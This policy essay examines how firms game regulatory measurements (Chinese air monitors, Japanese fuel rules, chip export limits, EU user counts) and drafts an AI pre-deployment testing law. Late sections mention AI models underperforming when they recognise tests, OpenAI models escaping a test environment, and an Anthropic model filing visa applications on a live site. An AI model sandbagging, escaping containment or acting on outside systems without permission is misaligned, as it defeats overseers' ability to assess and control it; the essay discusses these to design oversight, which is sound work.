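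Between 2012 and 2014, China automated its air pollution monitoring so that PM10 readings from the same instruments went straight to the central government. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared reports from 654 stations just before and after the change. Reported PM10 immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic meter, about 35 percent of the average after automation, while satellite readings showed no jump. Of the 74 cities they could analyze separately, 33 had significantly underreported PM10.

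Automation made it harder to change recorded measurements, so some officials interfered with the air reaching the instrument. In Xi'an, they stuffed cotton into the samplers. Caixin Global's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi'an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) reports that seven people received sentences of 15 to 22 months in one Xi'an case. In Linfen, officials interfered with six stations nearly 100 times in a year, and a court convicted 16 people, according to Shine's *Shanxi city clears the air over pollution*.

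In 2016 the central government took the monitoring stations from the cities and hired six private companies to run them. It paid the companies itself so that they would not depend on local officials, but cities could still hire the same companies for other work. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that after the reform a city became 16.6 percentage points more likely to give a contract to the company monitoring it, from a base of 12.5 percent. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

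After these contracts, pollution readings from the stations fell, but satellite readings did not. Cities also took fewer air pollution enforcement actions against firms within 15 kilometers of a station. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that in the cities involved, collusion canceled out 65 to 130 percent of the improvement from the reform.

### Heavier cars in Japan

Japanese carmakers could get easier fuel economy targets without falsifying any measurement, because Japan set targets that became easier in steps as a car got heavier. Under the targets for 2010, for example, a gasoline car of up to 1,265 kilograms had to travel 16 kilometers on a liter of fuel, but one that weighed a kilogram more had to travel only 13. If a car was just below that step, its maker could lower its target by almost a fifth by adding equipment or using heavier parts.

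Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found large numbers of cars just above the weights at which the target dropped. They estimated that the policy made about 10 percent of models heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms. Heavier cars use more fuel, so the rule encouraged some of the harm it was meant to reduce. They also do more damage to whatever they hit.

Regulators had a reason to consider weight, since a single target for every car costs makers of large cars much more than makers of small ones. But Ito and Sallee calculated that the weight-based system cost about twice as much as a single target combined with trading, in which makers of efficient cars sell credits to other makers. Legislators who want to keep adjusting for weight could replace the steps with a smooth slope, though each added kilogram would still make the target slightly easier to meet.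 An AI law that relaxes its duties for models below a certain size could similarly lead developers to split a system into several smaller models.

### The European carbon market reserve

The EU requires power plants, factories and airlines to hold an allowance for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. After the 2008 financial crisis, companies needed fewer allowances than expected, and a large surplus built up. Prices were well below €10 when the EU created the Market Stability Reserve in 2015, according to Budín (2026), in *EU ETS allowance surplus falls, but over 190 million to be withdrawn*. Since 2019 the reserve has adjusted the supply according to a formula:

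surplus = allowances issued since 2008 − allowances used or canceled − allowances in the reserve

| Surplus at the end of the year | Change to auctions over 12 months from the next September |
|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | Withhold 24 percent of the surplus |
| 833 to 1,096 million | Withhold the amount above 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | None |
| Below 400 million | Release 100 million |

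The surplus for 2024 was 1,148,049,585 allowances, so the reserve took in 24 percent, or 275,531,900 (European Commission (2026)). The surplus for 2025 was 1,023,494,202. Subtracting 833 million leaves 190,494,202, the number The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes* gives for the year from September 2026.

The middle band, which the EU added in 2023, greatly improves the design. Under the earlier rule, the reserve would have withheld about 200 million allowances if the surplus was just over 833 million, and none if it was just under. At €70 each, those allowances are worth €14 billion, which creates a strong incentive to dispute even tiny errors in the measured surplus. Now the amount withheld starts from zero at 833 million. The two formulas also give the same result at 1,096 million, about 263 million allowances, so there is no jump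 there either.

Prices passed €20 in 2018, as traders anticipated a smaller supply, and briefly exceeded €100 in February 2023. The reserve almost certainly contributed, but the EU also lowered its cap on emissions and adopted a stricter climate target, and expensive gas led power companies to burn more coal, so nobody can attribute the whole rise to the reserve.

The trigger responds slowly, since the surplus at the end of December 2025 determines auctions until August 2027, 20 months later. Critics also dispute the count. *EU ETS review* (2026), by the climate research group Sandbag, finds only 874 million allowances in circulation and attributes the difference to how aviation was treated before 2024. By that count, the reserve would withhold about 41 million allowances instead of 190 million.

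The EU is debating what to do with allowances in the reserve. Those above 400 million currently become invalid, and 3.2 billion had been invalidated by the end of 2024 (The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market reform seeks to end invalidation of surplus emissions permits*). In April 2026 the Commission proposed keeping allowances above that limit as a buffer (Enerdata's *EU Commission seeks to reinforce ETS stability with MSR changes*, 2026). That would give the EU more to release in a shortage, but it could let companies emit more later. The change had not taken effect when the Commission published the new surplus in May. A broader reform proposal would also redefine the surplus (Oeko-Institut's *Out of balance*).

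Lawmakers have therefore adjusted this trigger several times but kept it, whereas Congress dropped the emissions test in the American clean electricity credits. The trigger has withheld allowances every year since 2019 without a new vote. The release at 400 million is still untested because the surplus has never fallen that low. The count is also harder to manipulate than an air sample, since an official registry records every allowance and no single company controls the total.

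### Making a measurement harder to game

Random timing costs little and makes cheating much riskier. Suppose a factory pollutes heavily on ten days and a monitor runs one day in six. If the dates are public, the factory can avoid every one. If the agency instead gives each day a one-in-six chance of being monitored, the chance of missing all ten is (5/6)^10, or about 16 percent. Keeping a regular schedule unpublished helps less, because anyone who watches the technician's visits can work out the pattern.

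Continuous measurement removes the gaps between measurements, and it doesn't have to cost more. The EPA's inspectors estimated that a continuous PM2.5 monitor costs an average of $22,456 a year, and a filter-based one $41,151. Continuous monitors still need protection against tampering, such as cotton placed in the inlet, and against regulated companies that can watch the readings and respond within minutes. To prevent such responses, an agency can delay publishing the data if the public doesn't need an immediate warning.

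Whoever runs the instrument should depend as little as possible on the party being measured. China's contracts show that controlling the monitoring fee is not enough. The rules should also bar the monitoring company from doing other work for that party during the contract and for some years afterward. Fewer companies may then bid, and the government may have to pay more.

A second instrument is useful even if less accurate, as long as the same person can't influence both. Satellites measure ground-level pollution poorly, but when China's official pollution readings jumped, satellite data showed that the air had not suddenly become dirtier. When two such measures diverge, a regulator should investigate before deciding which is right.

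AI models can also recognize tests, so an AI regulator could compare a model's test results with a random sample of its work for real users. Reviewers would have to protect those users' privacy, and they could not put the public at risk to test for a dangerous ability. Such samples are therefore better for checking how a model behaves than for finding the limit of what it can do.

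## Detecting firms and products that stop just below a threshold

When Japanese carmakers added weight to qualify for easier fuel targets, far more models than expected weighed just enough to qualify. Economists call this bunching, an unusually large number of firms or products just on the favorable side of a threshold. A regulator can look for it without inspecting any firms, if there are many firms and their recorded sizes are accurate.

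### Measuring the excess

Suppose a duty begins when a firm has 50 employees. An analyst counts the firms of each size and sets aside the counts near 50, where the rule may have changed firms' behavior. She fits a smooth curve to the remaining counts and extends it across the gap to estimate how many firms of each size would exist without the rule.

| Employees | Firms expected from the curve | Firms observed | Difference |
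|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 104 | 104 | 0 |
| 48 | 102 | 122 | +20 |
| 49 | 100 | 190 | +90 |
| 50 | 98 | 28 | −70 |
| 51 | 96 | 66 | −30 |
| 52 | 94 | 84 | −10 |
| 53 | 92 | 92 | 0 |

The 110 extra firms just below the threshold match the 110 missing just above it, which suggests that firms that would have had 50 to 52 employees stopped at 48 or 49. Chance is unlikely to explain the excess, because the curve predicts 202 firms with 48 or 49 employees, and random variation would typically change that total by about 14, the square root of 202. Dividing the excess by the roughly 100 firms expected at each size gives 1.1, a rough measure of how many employees a firm near the threshold will give up to avoid the duty.

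Bunching can have innocent causes, such as people's preference for round numbers or another law that uses the same threshold. The analyst can check by repeating the calculation for years before the rule existed, or at a size where no rule begins. But a clear excess doesn't show how firms stayed below 50. They may have stopped hiring, split into two companies or reported a false headcount.

### French firms with 49 employees

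Many French labor laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, which must set up a works council and a profit-sharing scheme, among other duties. In *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied French firms between 1995 and 2007. In their model, better managers run larger firms, and without the rules the number of firms would fall smoothly as size increases. They used the departure from this pattern around 50 employees to estimate that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labor, or a little more than one average salary a year for a firm with 50 employees.

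The cost to the economy depends on how far wages can fall. In a 2013 version of the paper, Garicano and colleagues put the loss below 1 percent of GDP if wages adjust freely and above 5 percent if they can't fall. The published article's main estimate, which assumes partly flexible wages, is 3.4 percent. Workers lose the most, while small firms, which the rules don't cover, gain.

These estimates assume that firms with 49 employees on paper really have 49. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, found that the peak in the number of firms at 49 employees appears in tax returns, where employers state their own headcount, but disappears when headcount is rebuilt from individual workers' social security records. Employers face no substantial penalty for understating headcount on a tax return, and doing so can help them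 escape the labor rules. Comparing firms on either side of the threshold and following firms over time, the researchers also found that the threshold may have only limited effects on firms' performance and growth.

The social security records are strong evidence of misreporting, though the two sources may count part-time or temporary workers differently, which could explain some of the gap. If misreporting explains most of the peak, the economic cost is smaller than Garicano and colleagues calculated, but the rules protect fewer people. For example, a firm with 55 workers that reports 49 loses no output, but its workers may have no works council.

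If firms avoid hiring a fiftieth worker, the legislature should phase the duties in more gradually, but if they hire the worker and conceal the hire, inspectors need access to the social security records. The policy brief *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda et al., 2022) recommends considering more direct checks on whether firms comply.

### Nvidia and the chip limits

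In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a license only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800. Officials took both values from the manufacturer's manual or brochure.

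Nvidia's A100 chip reached both limits. Within about a month, the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but a slower connection. It later sold the H800, a similarly modified version of its faster H100.

| Chip | Processing score | Connection speed (GB/s) | Status for sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed in 2022, restricted in 2023 |
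| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Allowed in 2022, restricted in 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed in 2023, halted in April 2025, allowed again that July |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Officials have considered each application since January 2026 |

A slower connection matters because a large training run uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But programmers can reduce the delay by moving less data between chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s with software written to do this.

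In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped using connection speed as a criterion and restricted chips that exceeded either the old processing limit or a new "performance density threshold". The new threshold, meant to "preempt future workarounds", applies to a chip's processing score divided by its area in square millimeters. According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*, the aim was to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. For example, two chips that each score 2,400 can do as much arithmetic as one that scores 4,800. If each of the two measures 400 square millimeters, its density is 6, above the new limit of 5.92.

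The 2023 rule also created a second tier for weaker chips. Export Compliance Daily reports that this tier covered scores from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and scores of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could sell some of these chips after notifying the government, which had 25 days to review the sale.

Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It scored 2,368, about 1 percent below the limit of 2,400, and its density was about 2.9. Its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it good at inference. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

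In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X scores about 20,900, so officials apparently set the limit to fit existing products.

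The January 2026 rule makes it harder to design a new chip just below the limit, because it covers only chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment, and the exporter must explain any change in a chip's specifications. Sales to China can't exceed half of the product's American sales. These checks are much stronger than relying on the manufacturer's published specifications, though officials still decide each application. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the bureau's head pressed staff to approve sales faster.

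A Chinese company could also avoid the limits by renting chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, now requires a license to supply chips to data centers that give such companies a significant amount of computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is a combined processing score of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centers that already provide more than this have 90 days to obtain a license.

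The rule adds together data centers that share work over a network, so a provider can't avoid it by using several connected buildings. It also applies if a data center changes its customers after buying the chips. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese companies from the rest. A provider could still spread those customers over unconnected sites, but that would make it harder for the customers to train one large model, which is the use that worries officials most.

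### Whether designing to the limit is evasion

Nvidia sold the A800 legally because the government required a license only for chips that reached both of two published thresholds. Companies need to know what they may sell, but publishing a limit also encourages them to build products below it. When Nvidia announced the A800, it said the chip met the government's clear test and that customers couldn't reprogram it to exceed the limit.

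But a chip can comply with the rule while defeating its purpose. The bureau said in 2023 that some chips below the first limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". That December, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit to enable Chinese AI work, she would control the new chip the next day. Controlling chips that quickly would discourage such redesigns, but companies could hardly use the published limit for planning.

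Whether a redesign is gaming depends on how much it reduces the danger. A carmaker that redesigns an engine to emit slightly less than the legal limit has made the reduction the law was meant to produce. The A800 had all of the A100's processing power and two-thirds of its connection speed, so the redesign did little to slow Chinese AI training. The H20 was a much larger reduction, with about 15 percent of the H100's processing power. Its remaining danger came largely from its fast memory, which the 2023 limits didn't measure.

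The main mistake in the 2022 rule was that it covered only chips that reached both thresholds. Nvidia therefore needed to reduce only one of the two quantities, and it chose the one its customers could best do without.

### User numbers in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services must assess and reduce risks to children, elections and public security, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. They count their own users and publish the figure every six months.

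Counting users is difficult when people don't log in, because someone with a phone and a laptop looks like two users. Suppose a service records 60 million devices. If the average user has 1.3 devices, the service has about 46 million users and is above the threshold. If the average is 1.5, it has 40 million and is below it.

Companies also disagree with the Commission about whom to count. The online clothing shop Zalando reported about 83 million users but argued that only its business with outside sellers should count, which would have left about 31 million. The EU's General Court rejected this in September 2025 because Zalando couldn't show which users had seen only its own products. The ruling sensibly requires the company that holds the data to separate the users.

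Some services have reported user counts below the threshold of 45 million. Pornhub reported 33 million in 2023, but the law lets the Commission use information from other sources, and it brought Pornhub under the stricter rules that December. The messaging service Telegram reported 41 million in February 2024. Six months later it said only that it had significantly fewer than 45 million, while Commission officials examined whether its count was right. A figure just below the threshold is a good reason to check the count, but it doesn't prove that the count is false.

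OpenAI, for example, declared 41.3 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to March 2025, just below the threshold, then 120.4 million for the next six months. *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (Southern, 2026) gives a later figure of 159.1 million. The first figure was below the threshold only because the service was still growing quickly towards it.

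The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The stricter duties apply from January 2027, more than a year after OpenAI reported nearly three times the threshold number of users. Duties triggered by user numbers can therefore take effect late even when the company reports those numbers openly.

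The reported number also covers only part of ChatGPT. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that people often use the chatbot without searching the web. The designation doesn't appear to separate the two functions, and it is unclear how far the duties extend to ordinary chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function anyway, as a "related system". If only searches count toward a threshold, a company could lower its number by having its chatbot answer more questions without searching. If the law is meant to address risks from the whole product, the threshold should count all of the product's users.

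### Why the test is weak for frontier AI

France has thousands of firms with about 50 employees, but only a few companies train models near 10^26 FLOP. Suppose an analyst expects two models a year just below that threshold and finds four. She would find four or more about 14 percent of the time without any avoidance, by the Poisson formula used earlier for incident reports, and the four are hardly independent evidence if one company made them all.

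Detecting developers that stop just below a compute threshold also requires accurate figures. Estimates of a secret training run can be wrong by a factor of three, so they can't distinguish a model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP from one at 3 × 10^25. The smooth curve expected without a threshold is also hard to draw, because typical training runs change so much from year to year. A developer that avoids the threshold by distillation may also end up far below it, where nobody would look for an excess of models.

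Anthropic's December disclosure gives too little detail to test for bunching. Better algorithms, rather than an attempt to avoid the law, could explain why so many of the company's models fall below the threshold.

A regulator could instead require every developer above a tenth of the threshold to confidentially report its training compute and the original plan for the run. If a developer planned to use 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP but cut the run to 9.9 × 10^25 after consulting lawyers, that would be better evidence of avoidance than a statistical test. Auditors could check the report against computer logs and spending.

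Cloud companies' records offer another check. Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10^25 FLOP, but its cloud provider's records show that it used 30,000 H100s for 120 days. At full speed with 16-bit numbers, those chips could perform 3.1 × 10^26 operations, so the reported total is 29 percent of their capacity. A more typical 40 percent would give 1.2 × 10^26 and put the model over the threshold. The lower figure could be accurate, since chips fail and developers run experiments, but the developer should have to explain it. This check doesn't work for a company that owns its chips unless auditors can see the company's logs.

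Employees may know why a company changed its plans, even though no log records the reason. SB 53 mainly protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who only counts training compute may not qualify. A law that relies on self-reported numbers should protect anyone who reports that a number is false.

### Making avoidance less worthwhile

Graduated duties reduce the reward for staying just below a threshold. If duties costing $10 million all begin at 10^26 FLOP, a developer slightly above it can save $10 million by trimming its run. If the duties begin in ten steps of $1 million, the same trim saves only $1 million. The notification tier for weaker chips and the gradual withdrawals in Europe's carbon market both used this idea. But more steps mean more administration, and some duties, such as reporting a death, are hard to divide.

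Since 2020, many legal duties for French firms begin only after a firm has had at least 50 employees for five consecutive years. This gives growing firms time to prepare, but it also gives them a new reason to shrink briefly in the fifth year, because a year below the threshold restarts the count.

Adding a second measure makes a rule harder to avoid only if reaching either one triggers it. The 2022 chip rule required both, as does SB 53, which defines a large developer by compute and revenue. Each extra requirement gives companies another way to avoid the rule. A rule triggered by either measure causes more false alarms, so it suits a duty to notify the regulator better than a ban.

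An anti-avoidance clause lets officials disregard arrangements meant to keep a company below a threshold. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies, forbids them to split services to escape its thresholds. Proving a company's motive can be slow, and a developer that trains a model efficiently shouldn't come under suspicion for using less compute. It is usually easier to enforce a clause about facts, such as one that adds together all data centers that share work or all companies under the same owner.

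Some laws also let officials designate a company or product that falls below the threshold, as the Commission can for AI models. The Commission used such a power under the Digital Markets Act in April 2024 to cover Apple's tablet operating system, iPadOS, which had too few consumer users to meet the threshold but 11 times the required number of business users. The decision followed an investigation of about eight months and gave detailed reasons.

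The halt on H20 sales was much faster, but the government reversed it within three months, leaving Nvidia and its customers unsure what the limits meant. An AI regulator could avoid some of that uncertainty by publishing the grounds for designation in advance and imposing only testing and reporting duties while it investigates. It would still need enough information about models below the threshold to know which ones to examine.

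## Drafting a provision and testing it against past cases

This section uses an invented provision that would require outside safety testing of an AI model before its developer uses it, inside the company or in public. A real legislature would have to check every number in the provision. "The agency" is a government office for AI safety. "Use" means anything except training the model or testing it in an environment sealed off from the internet.

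Several real bills cover similar ground. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside assessors. Trahan issued a revised version in November without Obernolte's formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revision with two newer proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a requirement for independent testing of the most capable models. The House version has no such clause, and the bill will die if the two chambers don't agree by 5 January (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become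 the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

### Coverage, measurement and notice

> 1. This section covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^25 operations. It also covers any developer that, with its affiliates, spent more than $1 billion on AI development in the past 12 months. A covered developer must follow this section for each new general-purpose model above 10^23 operations.

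Either condition is enough, so a big company can't avoid coverage by training more efficiently. The spending test follows Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's argument for regulating developers instead of individual models. The July FRONTIER Act also has a spending test. Representative Scott Franklin, who supports the bill, defended the test as a way to spare start-ups, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Obernolte. But a "large frontier developer" under the bill must have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations, spent at least $1 billion over three years and earned more than $50 million. A laboratory with no product to sell could therefore spend $5 billion and stay outside that tier.

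A drafter could instead define the models by what they can do. A July 2026 Senate bill (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026) covers any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. This definition is much closer to the danger, but a developer can't tell whether it covers a model until somebody has tested the model.

> 2. Before a developer first uses a covered model, an outside tester must screen it for dangerous abilities in cyberattack and biology. One screen is an automated test with unpublished questions. In the other, experts attempt realistic tasks with the model's help and may retrain it. Each screen gives a score from 0 to 100. The agency must set both scales so that a score of 60 means the model could substantially help an attacker.

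As in Heim and Koessler's two-stage design, the provision uses compute to determine who is covered and the scores to determine what happens next. A single published test would be cheaper and more predictable, but developers could train their models to pass it.

> 3. The agency must choose the tester by lottery from an approved list and pay it from a fee on all covered developers. The tester may do no other work for a developer during the assignment or for three years afterward.

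Chinese cities gave extra contracts to the companies monitoring their air, so this clause controls both the tester's fee and its other business with the same client. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the developer hires its own assessor from those the government has licensed. The bill requires assessors to be independent of the AI industry, and officials must revoke an assessor's license if models it approved prove inadequately protected. But nobody could sue an assessor over a catastrophe unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury, so losing the license is the main penalty for careless work. The White House has also told developers to hire their own outside safety auditors, by 31 December.

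The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. These evaluators would have no customers to please, but the government would have to recruit and pay them. Funding is also a problem for licensing. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the July bill created the responsible office only through a definition, whereas an earlier draft authorized $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for technical experts.

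> 4. A developer must notify the agency at least 60 days before it expects to use a covered model. It must screen the unfinished model every month with practice tests from the agency, and report any score of 40 or more within three days.

If scores rise by 5 points a month, a report at 40 gives everyone about four months before the model reaches 60. The practice tests use different questions from the real tests, so the developer never has the real questions. California and the July FRONTIER Act both let a developer publish its report on the day of release, which is less work for the developer but leaves outsiders no time to prepare.

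### Consequences and combined scores

> 5. If either score reaches 60, the tester must complete a full safety assessment within 45 days, and the developer may not use the model until the assessment is complete. If both scores reach 60, or the assessment confirms the danger, the developer must also wait until the agency finds that the developer's safeguards meet a published standard. The developer must keep those safeguards in place until it is released under clause 8.

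One half of this clause acts when either screen flags a model, and the other acts only when both do. Suppose each screen catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. Acting on either flag catches 96 percent of dangerous models (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) but also flags 19 percent of harmless ones (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Requiring both flags catches 64 percent of dangerous models (0.8 × 0.8) and flags 1 percent of harmless ones (0.1 × 0.1).

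If 10 of 100 models were dangerous, the "either" rule would send about 27 of the 100 for assessment, including nearly all the dangerous ones. The "both" rule would immediately hold back about seven, six of them dangerous. An unnecessary assessment delays a product by up to 45 days, but the wait for approved safeguards could last much longer, so holding a model back should require stronger evidence than sending it for assessment.

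These figures get worse if the same models fool both screens. With a correlation of r between the screens' errors on dangerous models, where 0 means independent and 1 means that they always err together, the chance that both miss is:

0.2 × 0.2 + r × 0.2 × 0.8

The table shows the share of dangerous models each rule catches, and then the share of harmless models it flags. It assumes the same correlation for harmless models.

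| Rule | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either score | 96% / 19% | 88% / 14.5% | 80% / 10% |
| Both scores | 64% / 1% | 72% / 5.5% | 80% / 10% |

When the two screens' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the "either" rule misses 12 percent of dangerous models, up from 4 percent when the errors are independent. The "both" rule catches more dangerous models than it does with independent errors, but it also flags over five times as many harmless ones. If the errors are identical, the second screen adds expense without improving accuracy.

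A model that underperforms whenever it recognizes a test would lower both scores. Clause 2 lets the experts retrain the model partly because retraining probably makes an ability harder to hide. A tester can estimate how often both screens would fail together by telling a model with known dangerous abilities to underperform, as OpenAI did with Astra, and counting the times both miss it.

The power to delay a model's release is the most contentious part of the clause. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposal for mandatory federal tests in which the evaluator could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. Under those rules, an understaffed evaluator could run out of time, and developers could release models before testing was finished. At the other extreme, the MONITOR Act requires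 approval before the release of any advanced model.

California's SB 53 is milder than any of these. It lets companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, which officials can check. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* defends this approach because acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, though it also says California needs a stronger system of evaluation. Clause 5 carries the same risk of entrenchment, because its tests may turn out to measure the wrong abilities. Leaving the tests to the agency instead of writing them into the statute makes such a mistake easier to correct.

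### Disputes, revision, release and dates

> 6. A developer may dispute a score within seven days. Until the agency decides the dispute, the developer must act as though the score were correct.

The duty stays in force during a dispute because otherwise every developer with a bad result would have a reason to start one. However, this means a developer with a harmless model loses sales until the dispute is resolved. Emergency orders under the July FRONTIER Act work similarly. They take effect when the developer receives them and stay in force unless a listed exception applies.

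> 7. The agency must review the numbers in this section every year and may change them with six months' notice.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025, would require a joint resolution of Congress to change the definition of covered systems. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the bill, which would also bar developers from releasing covered systems without government testing. Requiring a resolution keeps elected officials in control, but it would be far too slow for updating a compute threshold.

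> 8. The duty in clause 5 to keep safeguards ends when both scores have been below 50 in two consecutive rounds of testing, at least 90 days apart and by different testers.

A score might fall because the developer has removed a dangerous ability, or because the agency has adjusted the scale after society's defenses improved. It might also fall by chance, so the release threshold is 50 rather than 60. Suppose a model's true score on one screen is 60 and random error has a standard deviation of 4 points. With a single threshold at 60, the model would score below it in half of all tests, and a developer that tested three times would have an 88 percent chance of passing at least once. The model would score below 50 in less than 1 percent of tests, and would do so twice in a row in about one of every 26,000 pairs of tests.

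The gap also keeps some harmless models under restriction. A model with a true score of 55 has about an 11 percent chance of reaching 60, but if it does, it has only about a 1 percent chance of then scoring below 50 twice in a row, which would lift the restriction. The gap should therefore be a few times the usual error and no wider. The July FRONTIER Act instead requires each emergency order to state the conditions for lifting it. This fits unusual cases better, though developers can't know the conditions in advance.

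> 9. This section takes effect when the agency has approved two testers or on 1 July 2027, whichever comes first. If there are no approved testers by that date, a developer may hire any organization that meets the independence rule in clause 3. From 1 July 2028, every covered developer must put its most capable model through a full assessment each year, whatever its scores.

The yearly assessment is a second backstop, for models that both screens have missed. The first backstop, a date, prevents the agency from delaying the law by approving nobody. Under the July FRONTIER Act, officials could postpone outside assessments indefinitely by licensing no assessors. The assessments begin one year after officials license the first assessor able to do the work, or 90 days after a developer qualifies as very large, whichever is later.

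A fixed date alone would be simpler. But most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, and Hashim and colleagues consider that delay the Act's biggest problem, given the pace of AI.

### Four cases

The draft covers the Claude models that Anthropic trained with less than 10^26 operations, because the company almost certainly spends more than $1 billion a year on development. The July FRONTIER Act would cover the company if it had trained even one model above 10^26, but it would not require the company to publish reports on models below that threshold.

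The draft fails for a small company with a capable but cheaply trained model like DeepSeek-V3. If the company has trained nothing above 10^25 operations and spends less than $1 billion a year, it meets neither condition, however dangerous its model is. This amendment covers such models:

> 1A. The agency may order the screening of any other general-purpose model after publishing evidence that the model could score 60 or more. If either score reaches 60, clauses 5 to 8 apply.

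No wording can fix the case in which the developer has already published the model's weights, since other people will have copies.

The draft also fails when tested against the Hugging Face intrusion, a serious event in which nobody reported an injury. OpenAI's models escaped during a test, before any use that would have required screening, and the draft has no clause that deals with incidents.

> 5A. A developer must report to the agency within 72 hours of discovering that its model acted on another party's systems without permission, escaped a test environment or hid its activity, even if no one was harmed. It must immediately cut off that model's internet access in any test or internal work. Within ten days, the agency must order a full assessment or publish its reasons for not ordering one.

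The amendment would also have covered the visa applications that an Anthropic model filed on a live government site. These applications may not have justified an assessment, and the agency could have said so.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer must report any "loss of control" of a frontier model within 72 hours, even if no one is injured. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm, but argues that the government can still act only on large events. That is true of emergency orders, which require an imminent catastrophic risk, defined by the same casualty and damage figures as in SB 53. But officials could also order a new outside assessment of a very large developer after any reportable incident.

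The July bill doesn't define "loss of control", which could cause trouble. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, four years after a 2022 federal law passed, officials had still not settled which cyber incidents it requires companies to report. Clause 5A therefore lists what the model did. In August, after the intrusion, Representative Suhas Subramanyam proposed adding language on containing AI models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

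Astra's disputed result on the test of unwritten laboratory know-how shows two more gaps in the draft. Astra reached OpenAI's threshold only if refusals counted as correct. The draft doesn't say how to count refusals, so a developer and a tester could disagree, and it sets no deadline for resolving the disagreement.

> 6A. The tester must publish its scoring rules before each test and count refusals as correct. If a developer disputes a score, two other testers must repeat the screen within 30 days, and the middle of the three scores counts. If they miss the deadline, the developer may offer the model only to users whom the agency has approved.

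Using the middle score prevents one unusually high or low result from determining the outcome. The limited release is a compromise that lets a developer with a harmless model earn some money while it waits, though the developer gains much less from a slow retest than it would from a full release.

The last case is a threshold that nobody revises. Clause 7 lets the agency change the numbers but doesn't require it to, and the agency may well leave them alone.

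> 7A. The threshold of 10^25 operations in clause 1 halves every 1 January, starting in 2028, but never falls below 10^24. The agency may replace it with another number between 10^24 and 10^26 after publishing evidence for the change. When a quarter of covered models score above 90 on a screen, the agency must replace that screen within six months.

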